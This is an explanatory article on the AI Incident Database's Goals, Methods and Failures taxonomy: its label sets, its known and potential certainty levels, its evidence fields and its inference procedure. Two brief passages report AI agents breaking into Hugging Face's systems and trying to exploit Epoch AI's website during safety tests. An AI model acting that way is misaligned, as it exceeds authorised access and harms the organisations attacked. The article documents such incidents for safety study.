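# The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy of the AI Incident Database

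## The AI Incident Database and the problem of unknown causes

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is a scheme for coding the likely technical causes of accidents and other harms that involve artificial intelligence. Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor designed it for the AI Incident Database (AIID), a free public collection of such cases. Annotators read press reports and other public sources about a case, then record what the AI system was for, how its makers probably built it and why it probably failed. They can hardly ever examine the systems that failed, and much of the scheme's design follows from this limit.

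### What the database holds

The AIID opened to the public in November 2020 under the Partnership on AI, a body funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil society groups. McGregor (2021) introduced the database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* and put its purpose as a question: "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system"? For instance, a product manager planning a video recommender for children should be able to find incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos, and write the product's requirements accordingly.

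The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit that exists to advance the database, now runs it. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists McGregor as executive director, Daniel Atherton as lead editor and a board of three. It also lists substantial support from the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-science organisation UL Research Institutes. The database depends on a few people. The same page credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, while anonymous submitters, who rank second, together account for 156.

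*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of record that editors keep, reports and incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article, court filing, regulator's notice or company disclosure. An incident is the editors' short account of one event, with its own number, title, date and a description of about 500 characters. Editors attach every report on the event to that number. If a lawsuit or recall follows, they normally add a report to the existing incident rather than create a new one.

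Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports when McGregor described the database in 2021. McGregor valued having these reports partly because their writers disagreed about how much the technology and human factors were each to blame. Most incidents have far fewer reports. By March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident, according to MIT AI Incident Tracker figures cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In mid-November 2026 the AI Incident Database's home page showed an incident numbered 1828. The highest incident number is somewhat larger than the number of incidents because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates.

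The definition of an incident has become more cautious. In 2021 McGregor counted any case in which an AI system had caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm. Atherton and McGregor's current wording covers an event that allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment, and in which an AI system "is implicated". Editors therefore record what sources allege and do not rule on every claim. A system is implicated if it played an important part in the chain of events, even if it was not the main cause. The working test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

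Atherton and McGregor warn that an AI system's implication in an incident does not prove a technical defect. This matters for coding causes because an event can enter the database when nobody outside the company knows whether the software malfunctioned. A scam that uses a deepfake, for example, is an incident even if the tool that made the video worked as its developers intended.

Near-harms also count, but the rule is fairly strict. The system must have helped create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system must have broken the chain. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts its power, that is a near-harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues,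 2024) gives incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights, as an example of a near-harm. Hazards that have not yet led to any event go into a separate category, "issues".

This makes the AIID broader than most official schemes. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the definitions in the European Union's AI Act and those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) depend on whether harm has occurred.

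### Aviation's investigations and AI's news reports

McGregor had two models for the AI Incident Database, aviation and the public catalogue of computer security flaws. The American aviation database combines flight log data with the findings of expert investigators, who look at both technical and human factors. Each record includes details such as the weather, the aircraft and the phase of flight, and the full investigation report is added when it is finished. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and McGregor attributes part of the improvement in air safety to this practice of recording and investigating incidents.

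Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, which introduced GMF, starts from the same comparison with aviation, which has long had mandatory incident reporting "complete with analytical findings". AI had no such mandate when the paper was written, so analysts had to work on "open source" incidents, the paper's term for incidents known from public sources. The term does not refer to open-source software.

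The contrast was never total, and it has narrowed a little. Aviation also has a voluntary reporting system, run by NASA, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that that system's reports cannot show how often incidents happen overall or establish a stable trend. The law now requires reports of some AI incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires notice of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a California law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that a White House task force told AI developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately.

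However, a duty to notify an authority does not ensure an investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, notes that the EU regime does not require an independent inquiry, or require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but Californian officials said the event did not meet the state's reporting threshold. For most incidents in the AIID, then, no report comparable to an aviation investigator's is forthcoming.

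Annotators usually work from journalism or a short public notice. Incident 1825 is a typical example. On 9 November 2026, a self-driving bus hit a stone wall on its first day of passenger trials in Toyooka, Japan. In its notice, the city gave the time to the minute, the nearest bus stop and the number of people aboard, and explained that the bus had detected a large oncoming vehicle and swerved left to avoid it. The city listed the cause as "unknown", pending an investigation. This report is detailed by the collection's standards, but it does not establish whether the bus failed to detect the wall, misjudged the room it had, planned a bad path or steered badly along a good one.

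Even victims with technical expertise do not always establish which AI systems caused an incident. In Incident 1828, AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, during another firm's safety tests. Epoch published its own account but withheld the names of the models because it had not independently verified which ones were involved.

Paeth and colleagues describe a related difficulty with self-driving cars. Several incidents may involve the same vehicle model but have different causes (one car brakes for no reason on a highway, another misreads a stop sign), and the reports often lack the technical detail needed to tell the accidents apart.

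There is also a bias in what becomes public. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, cautions that news-based collections capture what organisations choose to announce and what courts, regulators and journalists bring to light. They miss the repairs that companies make privately. This gap matters especially for the analysis of causes, because the repair would often be the best available evidence of what had broken.

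### Four terms from machine learning

What a report would have to contain depends on where a fault in a learning system can lie. A *model* is the part of an AI system that turns an input into an output, such as a camera image into a list of the objects in view. Developers run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, the *training data*, rather than writing its rules by hand. A *neural network* is a very common kind of model, made of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers forward to one another. Training adjusts how strongly each unit influences the next.

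*Generalisation* is how well a model performs on inputs it was not trained on. A model that recognises pedestrians in its training photographs but misses them at dusk in the rain has generalised poorly. The weakness may come from the data, if few of the photographs showed rain at dusk, or from the way the developers built and trained the model.

Incident 36 shows how little a news story may reveal about the cause of a failure. In this incident, which McGregor uses to show how images can confuse a recognition system, a system in China publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. Perhaps the training data contained few printed faces, and the model generalised badly to them. Or perhaps the face-recognition model worked correctly, since it identified the right woman, and the fault lay with designers who included no check that a living person was crossing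 the road. The news story fits both explanations, but an engineer would fix the first fault with better data and the second with an extra component.

### Why there are several taxonomies

The AIID uses "taxonomy" to mean any structured scheme for labeling incidents. It hosts several and treats none as official. When the first one launched, McGregor (2021) explained in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the AIID offers no single source of truth, and that "reasonable parties" will have well-founded grounds for classifying an incident differently. For example, people can classify the harm in the Boeing crashes by recording the deaths, but to classify the causes they have to take some position on the software and the pilots.

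The taxonomies were also kept separate for an institutional reason. According to McGregor's founding paper, the members of the Partnership on AI often held diametrically opposed views. McGregor wanted to avoid negotiating one shared vocabulary for all AI incidents, so each taxonomy in the database had its own managers, who did not have to agree with any other taxonomy.

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* now shows three schemes in use: the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, GMF, and the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI. Each scheme's contributors are responsible for its content. Sidhu and colleagues criticize inconsistency elsewhere in the field but mostly accept this arrangement. They argue that conflicting definitions of an incident cause friction because legal obligations depend on the definition, whereas taxonomies can coexist because they are used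 to answer different questions, and a repository can use several at once. They add that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database. Their defence covers only differences between schemes. Two annotators who apply the same scheme to the same incident can still disagree, in which case at least one label may be wrong.

### Where GMF came from

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, supplied the first taxonomy in 2021. The taxonomy recorded the type and severity of the harm, the groups affected, facts such as the system's owner and sector, and a few broad causes such as "robustness failure". Pittaras and McGregor thought it covered the real-world impact of incidents in detail but included little about the technology, because it was not designed to explain in detail how a system had gone wrong.

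They also found the rest of the literature lacking. One chronological list of AI failures covered fewer than 20 incidents and did not analyse them. Other work discussed causes in general terms, with little technical grounding. The objection that most shaped GMF was that analysts could rarely apply existing taxonomies adequately to incomplete or uncertain information, which is all that is available for the vast majority of AI incidents.

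GMF addresses the problem of unknown causes by having annotators start with the system's goal, which is nearly always known, and then move to its methods, which can often be known. Only then do they infer the likely causes of failure, using expert knowledge and similar past incidents. They also mark how certain they are of each label. The approach assumes that people who know how such systems usually work can make informed guesses about one they have never seen. That seems reasonable for common kinds of system, but it is hard to verify because annotators will seldom have an investigator's findings to compare with their guesses.

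Pittaras and McGregor had several groups of users in mind. Safety researchers could look for recurring problems, policymakers could see which systems do the most damage, and companies could check whether a product under development is prone to a failure that has already happened elsewhere. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page also mentions auditors, who might look up which failures have accompanied a particular technique.

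The paper first appeared as a preprint in November 2022 and then at SafeAI, a workshop in Washington on 13 and 14 February 2023. It describes the work as early and includes a plan to open the coding of incidents to outside contributors. The database's GMF page lists Pittaras as the taxonomy's maintainer and McGregor as a contributor.

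## The three sets of labels: goals, methods and failure causes

GMF has three sets of labels, which Pittaras and McGregor named AI System Goals, AI Methods and Technologies, and AI Failure Causes. In the database, the field for methods is named "AI Technology" and the field for failure causes is named "AI Technical Failure".

The AI Incident Database's GMF page defines each field but does not define the individual labels. Most labels are standard machine learning terms, so readers can usually rely on their ordinary meaning. The few nonstandard labels are harder to interpret.

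### Goals

A goal label names the task a system was deployed to perform. The labels are broad and mostly use everyday words. "Autonomous Driving" covers systems that steer and control a vehicle, and "Translation" covers systems that turn text or speech in one language into another. "Face Recognition" means working out whose face is in an image. "Image Tagging" means attaching descriptive words to pictures, and "Content Recommendation" means choosing which videos, posts or products to suggest to a user. "Chatbot" covers systems that hold a conversation, although a chatbot is a kind of product rather than a task.

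The goal label describes the system's purpose, not what went wrong. In incident 1, where YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos, the natural goal is Content Recommendation, and it would be the same if every video had been suitable. A team can therefore use goals to look up earlier incidents with products like its own.

### Methods

Method labels describe how the system works inside. The set covers types of model, ways of representing data (such as turning words into numbers) and other features of the engineering. Six examples give an idea of the range:

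- A Convolutional Neural Network slides small filters across an image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge, and later layers combine these patterns into larger shapes.
- A Transformer is a neural network that relates each part of its input to other parts, for instance each word in a passage to the words before it. Most current chatbots use one.
- Collaborative Filtering recommends items to a person by finding other people who made similar choices in the past and suggesting what they liked.
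- Regression fits a formula to past data and uses it to predict a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default.
- Clustering sorts examples into groups by similarity, without anyone naming the groups in advance.
- Conditional Logic means if-then rules that a programmer writes by hand.

Conditional Logic involves no learning, so the set extends to the ordinary software around a model. That seems right, because the fault can lie in that software. In the jaywalking case, a system shamed a woman whose picture was on a bus. A conditional rule could have supplied the missing check for a living person.

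Pittaras and McGregor also expected the method labels to show how popular each technique is. The labels are a poor measure of popularity, because a technique's share of the database depends on both how many people use it and how often systems that use it fail in public.

### Failure causes

The paper defines failure causes as "technical reasons that lead to the emergence of real-world harms" once a system is in use. The fault may lie in the system's design, its specification, its engineering or the way its makers constructed it. Common labels include:

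- Concept Drift: the world changes after training, so that a relationship the model learned no longer holds. A fraud detector, for example, gets worse when criminals change their methods.
- Distributional Bias: the training data over-represent some groups or situations, and the model's outputs inherit the skew.
- Limited Dataset: the developers had too few examples, or too narrow a range of them.
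- Underfitting: the model is too simple, or had too little training, to capture the patterns even in its own training data.
- Generalization Failure: the model generalises poorly to new inputs.
- Lack of Transparency: people cannot readily find out how the system reached its output.

Some of these labels describe how a system failed, and others describe why. In the earlier example, a model misses pedestrians at dusk in the rain because few of its training photographs showed such conditions. Generalization Failure describes how the model behaved, and Limited Dataset gives a reason for it. Distributional Bias would also fit, since the photographs over-represented clear daylight. An annotator could reasonably choose any one of the three labels, or all of them, but an engineer would learn most from the two about the data.

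Other labels differ in ways that outsiders can rarely observe. An underfitted model does badly on both its training data and new inputs, whereas a model that generalises poorly can still do very well on its training data. To tell the two apart, an annotator would need the model's results on its training data, which news articles hardly ever include.

### The rules for labels and what they cost

Pittaras and McGregor set only a few rules for the labels and phrased some as suggestions. Each set is a flat list, with no broader categories above the labels. A label's name should have about one to three words, and its definition up to about 30. Each label should stand for a general category. Annotators can add new labels as they go and can apply several from one set to the same incident.

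The November 2022 preprint described the labels but did not mention how to arrange them. In the workshop version, the authors explained that they were holding off on a predefined structure until the taxonomy had developed further. This was sensible, because they had tried it on only 41 incidents. Any tree of categories drawn up then would have reflected that small sample, and annotators would have had to force later incidents into it.

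A flat list of labels makes the data harder to search. Convolutional Neural Network and Transformer are both kinds of neural network, and the paper's worked example also uses plain "Neural Network" as a label. Because a flat list doesn't connect the three, someone who wants every incident that involved a neural network has to know which labels name one and select each of them.

The MIT categories in the same database avoid this problem by having two levels. For example, Incident 471, about hate speech on Facebook in Ethiopia, has the broad domain "Discrimination and Toxicity" and the subdomain "Exposure to toxic content", so a researcher can count it at either level.

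Short names fit in a menu, and an annotator can read a 30-word definition in seconds. The length limit for names is loose in practice, since "Incomplete Data Attribute Capture" has four words. Definitions matter more, and 30 words probably cannot settle many borderline cases. The term "Distributional Learning", for example, often refers to learning what a word means from the words that tend to appear near it, which fits the translation system Pittaras and McGregor apply it to. But it is also one of the five most common "known" methods on the GMF page, and without a published definition readers cannot tell whether annotators used it in that sense for other kinds of system.

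The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) states that, for new taxonomies, definitions "should be clear enough to resolve classification disputes", and it strongly encourages guidance or examples. GMF did not have to meet this standard because it was already in the database.

The rule about general categories includes the example that annotators should write "Clustering" rather than "K-Means Clustering". K-means is a clustering procedure that divides data into a chosen number of groups by repeatedly assigning each data point to the group with the nearest average. Journalists almost never report this kind of detail, and if annotators recorded it, many labels would each apply to only one incident and allow no comparisons. Because of the rule, however, an engineer cannot use GMF to find out whether k-means fails more often than its alternatives.

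What counts as general is also a matter of judgment. Regression covers a wide range of statistical models, while Convolutional Neural Network covers one family of neural networks. A label's usefulness can change over time. Most chatbots now use transformers, so the Transformer label does little to distinguish one chatbot incident from another.

Open tagging is the most distinctive of the rules. Pittaras and McGregor started with no predefined goals, methods or failure causes. Annotators worked through incidents in batches and created labels when they needed them. Pittaras and McGregor hoped the lists would come to reflect a consensus among AI safety researchers. Open tagging suits a field that changes so quickly because nobody has to revise an official list before coding a new kind of system.

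Annotators took 20 to 30 minutes per incident when they also had to create labels, but roughly 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels already existed. The authors expected the average time to fall sharply once most of the important labels had been created.

Adding labels partway through also makes a missing label ambiguous, and this problem does not shrink with time. Suppose that annotators have coded 100 incidents and then add a failure cause for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a chatbot reads. Unless someone rechecks the first 100, the label's absence from one of them could mean that no such attack occurred or that the label did not exist yet. With a fixed list, annotators could at least have considered every label for every incident.

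### Several causes in one incident

In the first 41 incidents, annotators applied an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes per incident. Pittaras and McGregor attribute the multiple labels to failures with more than one cause, systems that combine several models or perform several tasks, and uncertainty from reports with little technical information. Because of that uncertainty, some of the labels may be rival explanations, of which only one is true, so the average of 3.78 does not mean that a typical incident had nearly four causes. Marking labels as "known" or "potential" helps a little, but two potential causes on one incident could still mean either that both applied or that only one did.

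In the paper's example of a failure with several causes, a system may show Distributional Bias that nobody can correctly diagnose or fix because of a Lack of Transparency in the underlying model. A hiring model, for instance, might give women lower scores because its developers trained it on the records of a mostly male workforce. The skewed records cause the unfair scores, which continue because the model is too opaque for the company to find out which inputs are responsible.

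An annotator would give this incident both labels, and the database would list them as two failure causes without recording that one hid the other. The same labels would fit a case in which the company knew about the bias all along and rejected applicants complained that nobody would explain their scores. The remedies differ, since the first company needs a way to inspect its model before it can correct anything, while the second could start fixing its data at once. An annotator can explain the connection in the discussion comment, but comments are free text, so a researcher who wanted to know how often opacity had concealed another fault would have to read them one by one.

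The fields also do not connect a failure cause to a method. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes one purpose of GMF as tying failure causes to technical components. Researchers can look across many incidents for methods and causes that tend to occur together, but the link is often missing within a single incident. For example, if a self-driving car's entry has three methods and the cause Generalization Failure, the labels do not identify which component generalised badly.

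Long-running incidents add to the problem. Paeth and colleagues, who include both of GMF's creators, point out that a company may replace its model, change its approach or add safeguards during an incident. Each change can bring new methods and sources of failure to annotate, although the goal usually stays the same. GMF's fields don't record dates, so methods that the company used one after another look as if it used them together.

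### Where the sets overlap

Whether a function is a goal or a method depends on its role in the system. Face Recognition is a goal, but Face Detection is a method. Detection finds where a face appears in an image without identifying whose it is. A recognition system normally has to do this first, so detection is a step toward another goal in most deployed systems. But if a shop used a camera that counted visitors by detecting faces and never identified anybody, detection would be the system's purpose. An annotator would then have to add Face Detection to the goals as well or find a broader goal, such as counting people.

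Two of the most common methods, "Visual Object Detection" and "Image Segmentation", are tasks. Object detection means finding and naming the things in a picture, and segmentation means deciding which pixels belong to which thing. Engineers often use a convolutional neural network, which has its own label, to do either one. The methods set therefore mixes the smaller tasks inside a system with the techniques that perform them. An annotator may correctly apply all three labels to one self-driving car, but the labels do not necessarily describe three separate pieces of technology.

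Failure causes can also overlap with harms. "Misinformation Generation Hazard" is among the most common labels in the set, yet it seems to describe a danger rather than a technical cause. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, the label describes the output but not why the model produced it. The MIT scheme treats misinformation as a domain of risk, as the AI Incident Database's entry for incident 471 shows, and it seems to fit more naturally there.

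The main difficulty within a single set is that some labels are near-synonyms. The GMF page lists both Content Recommendation and Automated Content Curation among the most common goals. Incident 1 could plausibly have either label, because YouTube Kids both selects videos for children and recommends them. Users filter incidents by clicking on a label, so filtering by one of these goals will miss any incident labeled only with the other.

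Some names also differ between the paper and the website. The paper has "Limited Training Data" and "Transformer Neural Network" where the website has "Limited Dataset" and "Transformer". These may be renamings rather than duplicates, but anyone comparing the paper with the current data has to guess.

The database's editors handle a similar problem differently when they tag the companies, people and systems involved in each incident. Atherton and McGregor give them a list of preferred terms. Editors search for existing tags before creating a new one, and they merge duplicates because these "fragment retrieval". They also pair a specific tag with a broad one where the evidence supports both, so "Waymo Driver" appears with "Automated driving systems (ADS)".

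These rules do not apply to GMF labels, but the pairing would work for them too. If an annotator applied both Neural Network and Convolutional Neural Network, readers could easily find the incident under either label without a hierarchy of categories. GMF already permits several labels per set, but Pittaras and McGregor do not require this pairing.

### The planned hierarchy

Pittaras and McGregor planned to consolidate the flat lists of labels into a structured hierarchy as more of the database was labelled. They would base the hierarchy on independently assessed annotations rather than design it in advance. They also considered linking GMF to other schemes, including CSET's taxonomy and the AI Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of weaknesses in AI systems.

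There is no sign that the hierarchy was ever built. Paeth and colleagues did not mention one when they reviewed GMF in 2024. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database's GMF page still had lists with no parent categories, and in September the site's list of taxonomies showed GMF as three plain fields next to the two-level MIT scheme.

A hierarchy would make searching easier, since it could place Transformer and Convolutional Neural Network under Neural Network and group the two content goals together. But it could not record that the hiring model's opacity hid its bias, because that is a connection between two causes in a single incident. To record it, GMF would need a way to link labels within an incident.

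## How each label records its certainty and its evidence

An annotator who applies a GMF label also records how certain the label is and can attach evidence for it. The AI Incident Database's GMF page lists 18 fields for this, six each for goals, methods and failure causes. Each set of six has one field for known labels and one for potential labels, and each of those two has its own snippets field and discussion comment field.

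Annotators set a label's level of certainty by putting it in the known field or the potential one. A field can hold several labels, and each snippet is stored with the names of the labels it supports. Comments aren't linked to labels this way, and each set has only one comment field per level, so an annotator who lists five potential failure causes has to explain all five in the same text. The page marks the label fields as searchable, but not the snippet and comment fields. The snippet field for known failure causes is named only "Snippets", unlike the other five snippet fields, so it is easy to mistake for a general field.

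### What "known" and "potential" mean

The database defines a known goal as one that the system "almost certainly" pursued. A known technology is one that the system's makers almost certainly used to build it, and a known technical failure almost certainly "contributes to" the system's failure. The potential fields have the same definitions, with "probably" in place of "almost certainly". Because a technical failure only has to contribute, an annotator can mark several as known without deciding which mattered most.

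Pittaras and McGregor use different words in their paper. "Known" conveys a "near-certain" degree of certainty that the label is relevant to the incident, and "potential" conveys an "above-average" one. "Near-certain" means the same as "almost certain", but "above-average" differs from "probably". "Probably" normally means more likely than not, whereas "above-average" depends on a baseline, which the paper does not give. For example, if an accident has three rival explanations and an annotator gives one of them a 40% chance, that is above the average of one in three, so the label would qualify as "potential" under the paper's wording but not under the database's.

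Annotators choose a certainty level by weighing everything they have gathered. Pittaras and McGregor mention the chosen passage, the technical detail and ambiguity in the reports, similar past incidents, and the technical knowledge of the annotator and the wider research community. They give no formula for combining these and leave the decision to the annotator.

A label can therefore be "known" even if no report states the fact it records. Since most current chatbots use a transformer, an annotator could be almost certain that a new one does and mark the label as known. But Paeth and colleagues describe the two levels as "known or observed" and "potential or likely", and nobody has observed the transformer in this case.

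An annotator can explain such a judgment in the discussion comment. Pittaras and McGregor want the comment to justify both the label and its level well enough for other annotators and editors to follow the reasoning. They consider comments especially important for labels that took a lot of expertise and research, which tend to be less certain. The database's field definitions are less strict and require a comment only "if needed".

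### Changing a level as evidence arrives

Pittaras and McGregor expected labels to improve over successive versions of the data. An early release might contain noisy labels from a small pool of annotators, with little evidence attached. Later versions would be corrected and verified, and the maintainers could set minimum standards for evidence and for agreement between annotators before offering the data for research. An editor upgrades a label by moving it from the potential field to the known field, and downgrades it by doing the reverse. The paper does not specify how much new evidence either change requires.

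The evidence about an incident can grow over time. On 28 October 2021, a self-driving car from the start-up Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign while changing lanes in California. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 151* page has ten reports on the crash and its aftermath. By mid-December, the press had reported that the state had suspended the company's permit for driverless testing. The suspension showed that the regulator was concerned, but not what had gone wrong. An annotator working then might have marked a software fault as potential. In March 2022, Pony.ai agreed to recall some versions of its driving software because of the crash. The recall would be a good reason to upgrade the label to known, although it might not reveal which part of the software was at fault.

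More reports about an incident do not always make its cause clearer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 16* page, on Google Photos labelling pictures of a Black couple as "gorillas", has 23 reports, the latest from 2023. According to several of them, Google responded by blocking the word "gorilla" and the names of some other primates. This would have stopped the offensive labels whether the cause was too few photographs of Black people in the training data or something else in the model, so it is very weak evidence about the cause.

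The GMF fields also don't show whether a label's certainty level has changed. On the same page, the record for the MIT categories, which software assigns automatically, has a revision number and a field showing whether a person has corrected it, but the GMF fields include neither. The page has a "View History" link, but a researcher who sees only the GMF fields cannot tell whether a known label was originally marked as potential.

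### A published record

Incident 253 is a useful example because its GMF record is short and contains both levels. In 2022, self-driving cars operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, repeatedly stopped in the streets of San Francisco and blocked traffic. The current version of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 253* page shows only one GMF field, the snippet for the known goal. A preview build of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 253* page shows the labels as well, though editors may have changed them since. Together, the two versions give this record:

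| Set | Level | Labels | Snippet | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Known | Autonomous Driving | An eyewitness account of as many as 20 "driverless cars" standing still for about two hours | None shown |
| Goal | Potential | None | None shown | None shown |
| Method | Known | None | None shown | None shown |
| Method | Potential | Image Segmentation, Geolocation Data | None shown | None shown |
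| Failure cause | Known | None | None shown | None shown |
| Failure cause | Potential | Software Bug, Hardware Failure, Backup Failure | None shown | None shown |

The snippet, from the *San Francisco Examiner*, fully supports the goal label. The word "driverless" would have been enough. The rest of the snippet describes the harm and gives no evidence about why the cars stopped.

The editors' description of the incident mentions that the cars allegedly lost their connection to Cruise's server, which is the best clue to the cause. All three potential failure causes are consistent with it. A software bug or a hardware fault could have broken the connection, and the lack of a working backup could explain why the cars did not recover quickly. The annotator may have reasoned this way, but left no comment to confirm it.

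The certainty level chosen for the failure causes seems right, since nothing in the published excerpts would justify "known". However, the three labels are hard to reconcile with the definition of "probably". If the bug and the hardware fault are rival explanations for one outage, they cannot both be more likely than not. Perhaps the annotator was using the paper's looser standard, or thought both faults had contributed.

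Another possibility is that the labels refer to different nights. One report describes three cars that stopped on a Saturday, the *Examiner* describes up to 20 on a Tuesday, and another mentions a night when almost 60 stopped. These outages may have had different causes, and the record has no way to match a label to a night.

### Evidence of behaviour and evidence of cause

The database defines snippets as passages that "justify the classification". A snippet can realistically do this for a goal. The snippet for Pony.ai's crash, from a collision report on the website of California's Department of Motor Vehicles, records that the car was in "autonomous mode" during the lane change. This shows both the system's purpose and that it was in control at the time.

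The snippet for Google Photos reports that Google had to apologise because its image recognition software had mislabelled photographs. The annotator linked it to the goal Image Tagging, which it supports well, and it also shows that the failure happened. But if an annotator attached it to Distributional Bias, it would look like evidence for a cause when it only describes the behaviour that the cause is supposed to explain. To infer that cause, a reader would need to know how the training data or the model's errors varied between groups of people.

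Incident 1, about unsuitable videos on YouTube Kids, has a much longer snippet. The current version of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1* page links the snippet to two goals, Content Recommendation and Content Search. The snippet clearly supports the first, since it describes how YouTube suggests and automatically plays further videos. It supports Content Search less well, because it doesn't mention users typing in a search. It also describes algorithms that filter videos for the children's app, which would better support a third goal in the record, "NSFW Content Detection" (NSFW, "not safe for work", means sexual or otherwise unsuitable material).

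A preview build of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1* page lists Adversarial Data, Lack of Adversarial Robustness and Tuning Issues as known failure causes of the same incident. In machine learning, "adversarial" inputs are designed to fool a model. The reports support the first two labels fairly well, because they describe thousands of videos that imitated popular cartoons and got past YouTube's filters. "Tuning Issues" presumably means that engineers chose poor settings for the system, and it is hard to see how an outsider could be almost certain of that.

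CSET's first taxonomy has a broad question about the type of failure, and one of its options, "Robustness", covers systems that operate unsafely because of the inputs they receive. For incident 1, CSET's annotator chose "Unknown/unclear", while GMF's annotator was almost certain of a specific weakness in robustness. The GMF label may well be right, but supporting it requires an argument about how the filters worked, and the public page shows no comment that gives one. The pages for incidents 16, 151 and 253 show no GMF comments either. This is a serious gap because a snippet alone can rarely establish the cause of a failure.

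### What a missing label could mean

GMF has no level for a cause that an annotator considered and ruled out. Suppose an annotator wondered whether the Cruise cars had a Generalization Failure and concluded that the lost connection made this unlikely. The record would look the same if the annotator had never thought of the label, had found too little evidence to decide, or had thought the cause possible but less than probable, which also has no level in GMF.

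CSET's taxonomies avoid some of this ambiguity because annotators answer the same questions about every incident. One question is whether the AI was embedded in a physical system, and annotators can answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". A "no" means that an annotator considered the question. This would be hard to do for every GMF label, because the lists are open and annotators would have to reject dozens of irrelevant labels. A field for rejected causes would be more practical if annotators used it only for explanations that a reader might reasonably suspect. For now, they can mention a rejected cause in a comment, but nothing prompts them to.

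Sometimes a label is missing only from an incident's web page. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 129* page, about Facebook's tools for removing hate speech, lists GMF among the applied taxonomies but displays no GMF fields. The page for incident 293, a crash between a Cruise car and a Toyota Prius, also shows no GMF fields between the list of taxonomies and the MIT record. An analyst should therefore check the searchable fields or the downloadable database before concluding that an incident has no labels.

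These ambiguities limit what an analyst can conclude from percentages. If 30 of 100 coded incidents carried the label Generalization Failure, the analyst could report at most that annotators had identified poor generalisation as a known or potential cause in those 30, not that the other 70 systems had generalised well.

### Counting at both levels

Neither level has a numerical probability. The GMF page shows 25 incidents with Distributional Bias as a potential failure cause. If "probably" means a 55% chance, about 14 of those labels should be correct, compared with about 23 if it means 90%. This also makes the annotators' judgment hard to test, because even if investigators later established the true causes, the definitions don't specify how often a "potential" label should be correct.

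Analysts should therefore avoid counting each potential label as a fraction of a known one, such as half, unless they also show how the result changes with other weights. A simpler method is to report two counts, one of known labels alone and one of known and potential labels together. Incident 1 has three known failure causes, or eight with the potential ones included. Incident 253, the Cruise outages, has no known causes and three potential ones, so a study that used only known labels would find no cause, while one that ignored the levels would report three uncertain causes as established.

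Including potential labels can change which cause looks more common. "Unsafe Exposure or Access" is a known cause in 47 incidents and "Distributional Bias" in 39. With potential labels included, Distributional Bias rises to 64. Unsafe Exposure or Access can reach at most 62, because it is not among the five most common potential causes and the fifth of those has 15 incidents. The order therefore reverses, as long as almost no incident lists Distributional Bias as both a known and a potential cause. The field definitions don't rule out such duplicates, so an analyst with the full data should count each incident only once per label.

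Annotators are also more likely to label a cause as known if outsiders can see it. Limited Dataset is the most common potential cause, with 26 incidents, but is not among the five most common known causes. Companies rarely publish their training data, so annotators seldom have the evidence to be almost certain that a small or narrow dataset caused a failure, even if such datasets often do.

The true number could fall outside the range between the two counts. It could be below the first if some known labels are wrong, or above the second if annotators missed a cause or thought it too unlikely to record.

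## How annotators infer methods and causes that reports leave out

When reports leave out how an AI system worked and why it failed, annotators infer this from past incidents with GMF labels and from expert knowledge of the technology. Pittaras and McGregor describe the procedure in six steps and demonstrate it on incident 72, in which a Facebook mistranslation led to a man's arrest.

### The six steps

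The paper uses a letter for each ingredient. I stands for the content of the incident's reports, and G, M and F for the goal, methods and failure causes. H is a set of similar past incidents, and T is the technical knowledge of people who work in AI, machine learning and AI safety. An annotator then proceeds as follows:

1. Code the goal (G) from the reports (I), which should take little speculation.
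2. Retrieve past incidents with the same goal (H). Their method labels, written M_H, show how annotators think similar systems worked.
3. Gather expert knowledge (T) about the new incident and the retrieved ones.
4. Infer the methods (M) from the reports, the goal, the past methods and the expert knowledge.
5. Search the database again, this time by method, and update H with the results.
6. Infer the failure causes (F) from the reports, the goal and the methods, together with expert knowledge and the causes recorded for the incidents in H (F_H).

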